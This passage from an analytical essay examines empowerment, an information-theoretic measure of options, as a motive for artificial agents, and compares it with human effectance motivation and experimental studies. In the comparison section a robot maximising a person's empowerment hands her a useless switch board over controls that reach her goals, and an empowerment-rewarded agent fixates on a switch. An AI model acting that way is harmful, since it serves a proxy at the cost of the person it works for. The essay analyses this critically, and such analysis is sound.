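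The theorem doesn't imply that more empowerment always means better adaptation. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of small worlds. A similar example has three rooms, each with a random reward drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. In one world, the agent has two levers, each of which always leads to a different room. In the other, it has three levers, each of which leads to its own room 85% of the time and otherwise to one of the other two at random.

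| | Empowerment | Average reward after learning the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable levers | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three less reliable levers | 0.83 bits | 0.66 |

An empowerment maximizer goes to the two levers and gives up some reward. Overlap between outcomes quickly reduces the information its actions carry about them, while having a third room to choose from raises the average reward.

The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds. Ji and colleagues show that an agent can have unlimited empowerment and still gain almost nothing when the rewards arrive, because its skills may all end in nearly the same place. Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 for every metre the agent moves, and the agent can choose among 1,024 stopping points, all within a millimetre of each other. It has 10 bits of empowerment, but the best stopping point is worth at most 0.001 more than the worst.

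The guarantee also holds only if all states are equally likely to matter for reward. If some are more likely to matter than others, a state can offer any amount of information but almost no ability to adapt, because the rewards may depend on something the agent controls poorly.

The theorem partly answers the final-ends objection. It shows that empowerment is worth having as a means if the agent will later acquire ends, the world has a limited number of distinct states, and nothing is known about which states will matter. Without those conditions, an agent that wants empowerment only as a means may be making a mistake. An agent that wants it for its own sake isn't making that mistake, but it can't use the theorem to justify its desire.

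### Options that serve no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares empowerment with a goal-based measure of power proposed by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. They list the goals a person might have and take the probability that she would attain each one if she pursued it. They then raise each probability to a fixed power, add the results, and take the logarithm. With four possible goals, each certain to be attained if pursued, the measure equals log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

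In the comparison, a robot can give a person either a board of seven switches that affect none of her four possible goals or controls that let her reach any of them. She has three steps. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so the board allows 8³ = 512 histories. The useful controls allow only 13, because she can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none.

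| | Switch board | Controls that reach the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole history | log₂ 512 = 9 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Chance of attaining a goal she pursues | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes her empowerment gives her the board. It does so even if we count only final states instead of whole histories, because the board still has 64 possible patterns, or 6 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for the other controls. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

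Someone who can reliably reach many separate goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, though empowerment may come without any power over goals. This is because an observer could often tell from the outcome which goal she was pursuing, and that information has to pass through her actions. If she has two goals and a 90% chance of attaining whichever one she pursues, her empowerment is at least 0.53 bits.

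Empowerment and the guaranteed minimum from attaining goals can rank states differently, and how often they do depends on the world. The same study simulated 50,000 states with random outcomes and treated every outcome as a possible goal. The two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These worlds contained nothing like the switch board, so the rankings would probably agree less in worlds full of pointless controls.

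The switch board is a bad choice for a person because it serves none of her goals. An agent that desires only open options loses nothing by choosing the board, because it has no other goals. But if the agent also had another desire, such as keeping a pump running, the board would be a bad choice for it too. Someone who proposes that an agent should want empowerment because options are useful can't also count choosing the switch board as a success.

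### Having options and never using them

The maze planner stops once it reaches the cell with the highest empowerment. Ji and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent starts in a corridor with a key at the far end. The key opens extra areas of the grid. An agent that seeks potential empowerment fetches the key and carries it to the middle of the room, where it has the most options. It then has no reason to explore the areas it can now enter.

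The agent resembles a miser, who wants money because of what it could buy but never buys anything. The agent does use some options, but only when doing so leads to more options later or when it can't stand still. It picked up the key and walked down a corridor, and it will do the same again if a better key appears.

Under Klyubin and colleagues' definition, an option can be real even if the agent will certainly never take it, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do. One might object that this isn't really an option, but we say something similar about people when we say that a loyal friend could betray us, although she never will. In this sense, though, the options belong to the agent's body and position. A different controller in the same body would have the same ones, so it would be misleading to praise the planner's desire for open options for giving it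 freedom of choice.

Rewarding the agent for using its options doesn't solve the problem, because effective empowerment is highest when the agent picks its skills at random in the right proportions. In the comparison with goal-based power, a person who pursues a goal in a fixed way adds no information beyond which goal she has, and maximizing the information in her actions would require her to act partly at random. An agent that only wants to exercise control would therefore use its options, such as visiting the extra areas of the grid, without having a reason to prefer one to another.

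Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses an agent designed to move around. Under the maximum occupancy principle, its only aim is to take as many different paths through actions and states as possible over its lifetime. Its reward at each step grows with the unpredictability of its actions and of what follows them. If only actions count, an agent that chooses among five actions with equal probability receives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step, and one that always stands still receives nothing. Food is valuable to such an agent only because it allows the agent to keep moving, which reverses the usual view that curiosity exists to help animals find food. The agent therefore always has something to do, but like the agent that exercises control at random, it has no particular destination.

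A desire for open options can't tell an agent which option to take when taking it would leave the agent with fewer. To decide that, the agent needs another desire. If it has one, hoarding stops being a problem. Suppose the maze planner also gets some value from an errand, and treats each bit of empowerment at each step as worth 0.1. It stands in its best cell, which offers 5.52 bits over five steps, and the errand takes it through cells that offer 4.5 bits for four steps. The errand costs

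4 × (5.52 − 4.5) × 0.1 = 0.41

so the planner runs the errand if it is worth more than 0.41, and then returns. Here the desire for open options works as a price on closing them. Klyubin and colleagues had this kind of role in mind when they suggested that empowerment might modulate an organism's built-in drives. Hoarding is therefore what the desire produces when it is the only one the agent has. It makes for a strange agent, but nothing in it is contradictory, because the agent wanted to have the options and it has them.

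### Which differences count

People who design empowerment maximizers often describe empowerment as universal or task-independent. Klyubin and colleagues mean that its definition is the same for every agent and environment. The preferences it gives an agent still depend on the agent's sensors and on how many steps ahead the agent looks.

Suppes describes several people who all want the widest possible freedom, each in a particular domain. One counts only civil liberties and another counts only economic choices. These two would disagree about a law that expanded trade and restricted protest, although both would say that they wanted as much freedom as possible. Each person ranks a menu A by the number of items in A ∩ C, where C is the set of options in that person's domain. Choosing C is the same move as choosing which variables an agent's empowerment covers, as SEE did for the ant.

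The horizon can also change which place an agent prefers. Suppose one place has eight rooms next door and nothing beyond them, and another has a single passage that leads, after ten steps, to a hundred rooms. An agent that looks one step ahead gives the first place 3 bits and the second 0. An agent that looks eleven steps ahead gives the first 3 bits and the second 6.6. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in grids divided by a wall with a door. Empowerment could be highest in the middle of each half with a short horizon, but with a longer one it was highest at the door, from which the agent can reach either half.

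A measure of power over goals is no more neutral, because its results depend on which goals somebody puts on the list. But within the set of outcomes the designer has chosen, empowerment is neutral in that it counts every distinguishable outcome exactly once in a world without chance, as Pattanaik and Xu's first assumption requires. An agent whose sensor can tell a cured patient from a sick one, and a red lamp from a green one, will value control over the patient and control over the lamp equally, at 1 bit each.

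## Comparing the agent with a person who wants to feel effective

People also enjoy control that serves no further purpose. A toddler who has discovered a light switch will flick it on and off until someone stops her. An empowerment maximizer with a camera would value the switch too, so the toddler and the agent seem to want the same thing.

### The urge, the feeling and the competence

White (1959) named the toddler's motive in *Motivation reconsidered*. Most psychologists at the time explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, which arise from a bodily lack and fade when it ends. Psychoanalysts, according to Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White*, concentrated on sex and aggression. Neither group could easily explain why monkeys work at mechanical puzzles for no reward, or why babies spend so long shaking and dropping things.

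White called this urge effectance motivation. Acting successfully on one's surroundings brings a feeling of efficacy, which is pleasant in itself. Over the years, the activity also gives the child competence, the ability to deal effectively with her surroundings. She bangs a pot because it is fun, not to become competent, but White thought competence was the urge's biological purpose. He also thought the pleasure lies in the activity while it lasts, so nothing ends the urge the way a full stomach ends hunger.

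This urge may be a desire to have effects or a desire to feel effective. Wikiversity's *Effectance motivation* (2021) describes the motive as one that a feeling of efficacy satisfies. Taken literally, this means that a child who felt effective without affecting anything would have what she wanted. But Nora's enjoyment of her tea doesn't mean she wants the enjoyment rather than the tea. Similarly, the child may want to have effects, and get the feeling when she notices that she has had them.

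Susan Harter, who made White's idea testable in the 1970s, added that people enjoy success less when it comes easily. She gave schoolchildren anagrams of varying difficulty and recorded how much they smiled when they solved each one. They smiled more at the harder ones, up to a point, but got less pleasure from those that took too long.

Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy in 1977 for a person's belief that she can carry out the actions a result requires. He distinguished it from her expectation that those actions would produce the result. A piano student may know that pressing the right keys would produce the sonata and still doubt that she can press them. An empowerment planner normally has expectations only about results, because its list of actions is fixed and it treats them all as available.

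A person can also have high self-efficacy for something she doesn't want to do. A surgeon may be sure that she can remove an appendix but have no wish to do so today. Deci and Ryan (2000) criticize most motivation theorists for focusing on efficacy at reaching goals and ignoring the needs that make goals matter to people. In their theory, competence is one of three such needs, alongside autonomy and relatedness (ties to other people).

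The planner's empowerment estimate resembles Bandura's belief, and the rule that directs the planner towards high estimates resembles White's urge. Nothing in the planner corresponds to the feeling of efficacy.

### Having effects, feeling them and getting the credit

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from the 1970s on what babies enjoy. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile, and three-month-olds learned to kick. In similar studies, babies could set off a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pillow. They kept doing it even when they no longer watched, apart from a quick glance to check that it had worked. John Watson found that babies smiled and cooed when their own actions consistently produced the effect, but not when it happened independently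 of them. Rovee-Collier concluded that control over the consequences "seems to have become the reward."

These babies enjoyed having effects. A baby who lay beside a working ribbon and never kicked would have the same potential empowerment, but on White's account she would get no feeling of efficacy. The maze planner, which stops in its best cell, is in the same position. The babies look more like an agent with high effective empowerment, such as SEE's skill policy. A 2023 study that Yiu and colleagues cite found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still, and watch what happens each time. If the mobile moves exactly when the baby kicks, a baby who always kicks gets 0 bits through the channel, and one who kicks half the time gets 1 bit. Alternating makes the mobile move less than constant kicking would, so a wish to see it move doesn't explain the behavior. A wish to find out whether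 kicking moves the mobile would explain it as well as a wish for control would.

Adults also care about having options they don't use. Many people would mind losing the right to leave the country even if they had no plans to travel. But the planner would be satisfied with having many options and never using any, while a person in that position would still be missing something that White thought people want.

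The planner calculates its empowerment before it moves, whereas a person feels effective while acting. If the planner reaches a dead end, its empowerment is low, but nothing else about it changes. People, however, suffer when they lack control. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* reports that thwarting the need for competence lowers people's motivation and well-being.

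Feeling effective also depends on the past in a way that calculated empowerment does not. In *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) studied empowerment in the everyday sense by collecting video-game players' accounts of feeling powerful or powerless. Some players described heroic victories after long periods of failure, and some valued moments of powerlessness because they gave the story meaning. Suppose one player wins a fight at the first attempt and another at the fortieth, and both now stand in the same place with the same weapons. Both have the same empowerment under the formula, but the second probably feels far more effective.

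Some evidence suggests that a person's measured empowerment is related to how effective they feel. Yiu and colleagues cite work by David Melnikoff and colleagues (2022) that links empowerment to flow, the feeling of being absorbed in something one does well. Guckelsberger (2017) used the empowerment measure to generate game levels and found that players had qualitatively different experiences of them. The formula can therefore help a designer predict or shape how a person feels, even if the agent computing it feels nothing.

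Finally, people want credit for the effects they have. The babies in Watson's study did not smile at a mobile that moved by itself, and the empowerment formula likewise counts only what the agent's actions cause. But a person may also refuse credit for effects that she did cause. A chess player who learns that her opponent let her win will feel less effective, although her moves did lead to the win. By contrast, if an engineer doubles the number of lamps that an empowerment maximizer's switches control, the agent's empowerment rises just as much as if it had done the work itself.

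### A switch with many settings

The toddler eventually gets bored with the light switch, but *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment might fixate on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback.

Suppose the switch has 16 settings, each producing a different picture, and the agent knows how it works. The switch then offers log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A planner will stand beside the switch and may never touch it. An agent rewarded for the information its actions carry gets the most reward by choosing settings at random with equal probability, so it will keep flipping. The thousandth flip earns as much reward as the first because the formula doesn't account for what the agent has already done.

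Curiosity rewards do contain such a record. One common version treats the information an agent has gathered from an action as log₂(1 + N), where N is the number of times it has tried the action. The gain from one more try then shrinks:

| Times the agent has now tried a setting | Information gained from the latest try | Empowerment at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| 2 | 0.58 bits | 4 bits |
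| 10 | 0.14 bits | 4 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 bits | 4 bits |

The toddler's behavior is closer to the middle column. White held that effectance motivation subsides once a person has explored a situation so thoroughly that it offers nothing new, and the children in Harter's study got little pleasure from anagrams that were too easy. An empowerment maximizer, by contrast, does best when its mastery is complete.

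*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* compares the obsessed agent with people who are hooked on computer games, and suggests that even they stop because they run out of time, energy or money. It proposes giving agents a similar limit, in which each action uses up energy and the agent's movements become unreliable when its energy is low. If an agent low on energy gets the setting it chose only half the time, and otherwise a random one, the switch is worth about 1.2 bits instead of 4. An agent that plans ahead will leave to recharge before this happens. It will then come back to the same switch, because the limit doesn't change its preference, whereas a person who has exhausted a toy returns to it with less enthusiasm.

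Other agents can also interrupt the obsession by competing for the switch or making its effects less predictable. This fails if the agents divide the toys among themselves or become toys for each other. Suppose two agents take turns sending each other one of 16 symbols, and each reply always identifies the symbol received. Each agent then has 4 bits of control over what it hears next, even if the symbols mean nothing.

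Designers could instead build boredom into the agent. Salge and colleagues describe Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent according to how boring it finds its surroundings, so that it avoids both fully predictable and purely random situations. They also mention Luc Steels's autotelic principle, which has an agent look for challenges that stretch it without overwhelming it, much like the children Harter studied. They present empowerment as a complement to these methods, since an agent with high empowerment can satisfy their model while knowing little.

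White's child would be worse off in that position, because she also learns by playing. Yiu and colleagues argue that learning and empowerment are more closely connected than this. They say an agent that acquires an accurate causal model necessarily increases its empowerment, and an agent that seeks empowerment ends up with a better model.

Whether the first half is right depends on whose empowerment is meant. In the rooms with crossed wires, learning the wiring raises an agent's usable control from 0 bits to 0.50, but the room had already set that limit. Learning can also lower the agent's estimate, as when the corridor robot learns that the console is dead.

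Yiu and colleagues identify a real difference between people and most of the agents that researchers have built. A person who wants to be able to do more can practise where she is, and Yiu and colleagues think that building a better model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. Designers of empowerment maximizers usually treat empowerment as a feature of places and leave the agent's own knowledge out of the state that it can improve. The maze planner can therefore gain empowerment only by going somewhere else, so it might move to a room with a piano but would not learn to play.

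### Whether people want control or the feeling of it

Psych Web's *competence motivation*, part of an online psychology textbook, says that effectance involves "knowing or believing one can have an effect on the environment." Only knowing requires real control, so the same question arises for people as for the robot.

People often believe they have control when they have none. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) describes an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so picking one carried 0 bits of information about the result.

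Langer's ticket buyers don't show that people are content with the feeling of control, because they apparently thought, or half thought, that picking a ticket improved their chances. They were in the same position as the robot that walks to the dead console. To find out whether people want control or only the feeling of it, we need to study people who know the feeling is false and can have it anyway.

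Robert Nozick (1974) described such a choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A machine can give you any experiences you choose in advance. While you float in a tank, it stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and you don't know that you are in the machine. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

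Most people say they would refuse to connect to an experience machine. In a study Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% said they would not. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people were simply attached to the life they had. He told students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, and asked whether they would like to leave. 87% chose to stay when the life outside was that of a prisoner, 46% when he gave no details, and half when it was that of a rich artist in Monaco. If people refused the machine only because they cared about reality, nearly everyone should have left, or at least nearly everyone offered the artist's life.

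If respondents cared only about how life feels, the prisoner result would make sense, but it would be harder to explain why about half of the students would leave for a life they knew nothing about. The most likely explanation is that many people give some weight to real contact with the world and also dislike upheaval. The surveys also don't isolate effectance, since someone might refuse the machine because she would miss her children or doubted that it would work.

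An empowerment maximizer would also avoid the machine, but for a different reason. Because the user chooses her experiences in advance, nothing she seems to do inside affects what she experiences next, so her empowerment is zero even if we count only her experiences. If the machine responded to her choices as a video game does, a planner that measures empowerment over its sensor readings would climb in, just as it would choose a delusion box. Many people would still hesitate, which would be better evidence that they want control over something beyond their own experiences.

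People may even want effects that they will never experience. Someone can leave money to a school that will open after her death, or give anonymously and ask not to hear what became of the gift. The pupils' later success would give her no feeling of efficacy. It would also add nothing to her empowerment, because only effects that reach an agent's sensors do that. Yet she would probably say that she got what she wanted if the pupils did well.

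### Testing empowerment on people

Salge and colleagues suggest testing whether people use something like empowerment by checking whether they tend to prefer situations with high empowerment. Three recent studies compared what people do with what an empowerment measure predicts.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people in the game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements two at a time. Earth and fire make lava, for example. The players made about 4.7 million attempts. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and a complete collection has 720 elements. The game gives no points or prizes.

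The researchers counted how many new elements each element could help to make. The element "human" can help to make 83 others, and "alien" only one. This count is simpler than channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements that the player may not have yet. To approximate players' guesses about what would work, they trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on part of the game's list of combinations.

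They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one available to the player. The empowerment of a combination predicted choices better than a preference for elements the player had seldom used, with coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with many uses. Recent success in itself predicted stopping, perhaps because players liked to end on a success. Part of the link between empowerment and choices arose because players chose combinations they expected to work at all. When the researchers compared each choice only with alternatives that matched it in success or failure, the link remained but was weak, at 0.08.

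Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of an earlier game in the series. In Tiny Alchemy, 97 people saw normal names and pictures. In Tiny Pixels, 98 people played by the same hidden rules, but the pictures were scrambled and the names were nonsense words.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per player | 466 | 159 |
| Elements found per player | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
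| Coefficient for seldom-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The empowerment effect vanished when players couldn't use their knowledge of the world. We would expect this if players wanted options but could no longer tell where to find them. We would also expect it if they had made humans because humans are interesting, since nonsense names remove that interest as well as the clues.

Players in both smaller versions earned $0.10 for every element they found. An element that leads to 83 others is worth up to $8.30 in later earnings, while one that leads to a single other element is worth $0.10. Someone who cared only about money would therefore seek empowering elements to earn more. In the unpaid game, someone who wanted a complete collection would also seek them. Brändle and colleagues name two other explanations that might also fit their data: players may want to learn how the game works, or they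 may pursue particular goals, such as making a solar cell. Players also never have to choose between having options and using them, because an element stays in the collection for good.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a version of Crafter, the survival game in which SEE's agent built its tools. They played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. The researchers recorded which of the game's achievements each player reached. From these records they computed the entropy of the states the player visited, the information she gained by trying things, and her empowerment.

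Adult players with more entropy, empowerment or information gain reached more achievements. Among children, this held only for entropy and empowerment. An earlier preprint with the same title (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) had reported no link with information gain for adults either, so the case for empowerment as a special driver of adult exploration weakened between the two versions. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers take this as a sign that novelty may matter more early in exploration and control later.

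The study's method of calculating empowerment makes its link with achievement hard to interpret. The study estimated the outcomes of each action from what the player had seen, assumed that an untried action could lead to any state with equal probability, and added up the empowerment of all states. A player who reaches more states therefore adds more terms to her total. If the game had 100 possible states, trying one action once in a new state would add about 0.96 bits, because an action with a known result is easy to tell apart from one that could lead anywhere. Achievements such as making a pickaxe take the player to new states because they put new items in the inventory. A player who only wanted a pickaxe would therefore also score well on empowerment while getting one.

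Some of the children talked to themselves as they played. Typical remarks, such as "I wanna get the tree" and "I need meat!", suggest that they had goals of this kind. Getting the tree is a more specific goal than keeping options open. Among the ten children who spoke enough for the researchers to analyse, those who voiced goals more often also reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. The researchers caution that the sample is tiny and that keen players might simply talk more about their goals.

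The researchers also trained agents on novelty and on entropy, and adults explored further than either kind. They trained no agent on empowerment because calculating it at that scale required too much computation. The study therefore didn't test whether an agent seeking empowerment would play as people do.

Yiu and colleagues came closest to offering people a choice between kinds of control. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that changed stars dropped into them. Each machine had slots of different sizes. The first made the same size of star whichever slot was used, the second made a random size, and the third made a big, medium or small star to match the slot. The first two offer 0 bits of empowerment, the first because its output never varies and the second because the user can't control the output. The third offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

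Participants understood what the third machine was good for. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the new slot on the third machine. But the researchers had set this goal, and anyone who wants to make a particular star needs a machine whose output they can control.

The study's last question bears more directly on motive. When asked which machine they would keep to "work to make new things," 49% of children and 75% of adults picked the third. For play, 59% of adults picked it but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were split almost evenly among the three machines. Both groups moved towards the random machine when the question was about play. An agent that wanted only empowerment would keep the third machine for either purpose. White based his account on play, but the children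 showed no preference for control when choosing a machine to play with. They may like surprises, or they may have answered a hypothetical question carelessly.

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults chose between two machines. One let the user control a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Both machines provide 1.58 bits of empowerment, so empowerment gives no reason to prefer either. But most participants chose the machine that controlled what they had been asked to change. When the goal was to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults kept the size machine. When it was to make brighter things, 71% of children and 88% of adults kept the brightness machine.

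None of the three studies required people to give anything up for options they had no use for. A version of the alchemy game could do that if using an element destroyed it and players knew beforehand that some elements with many uses led to nothing they cared about.
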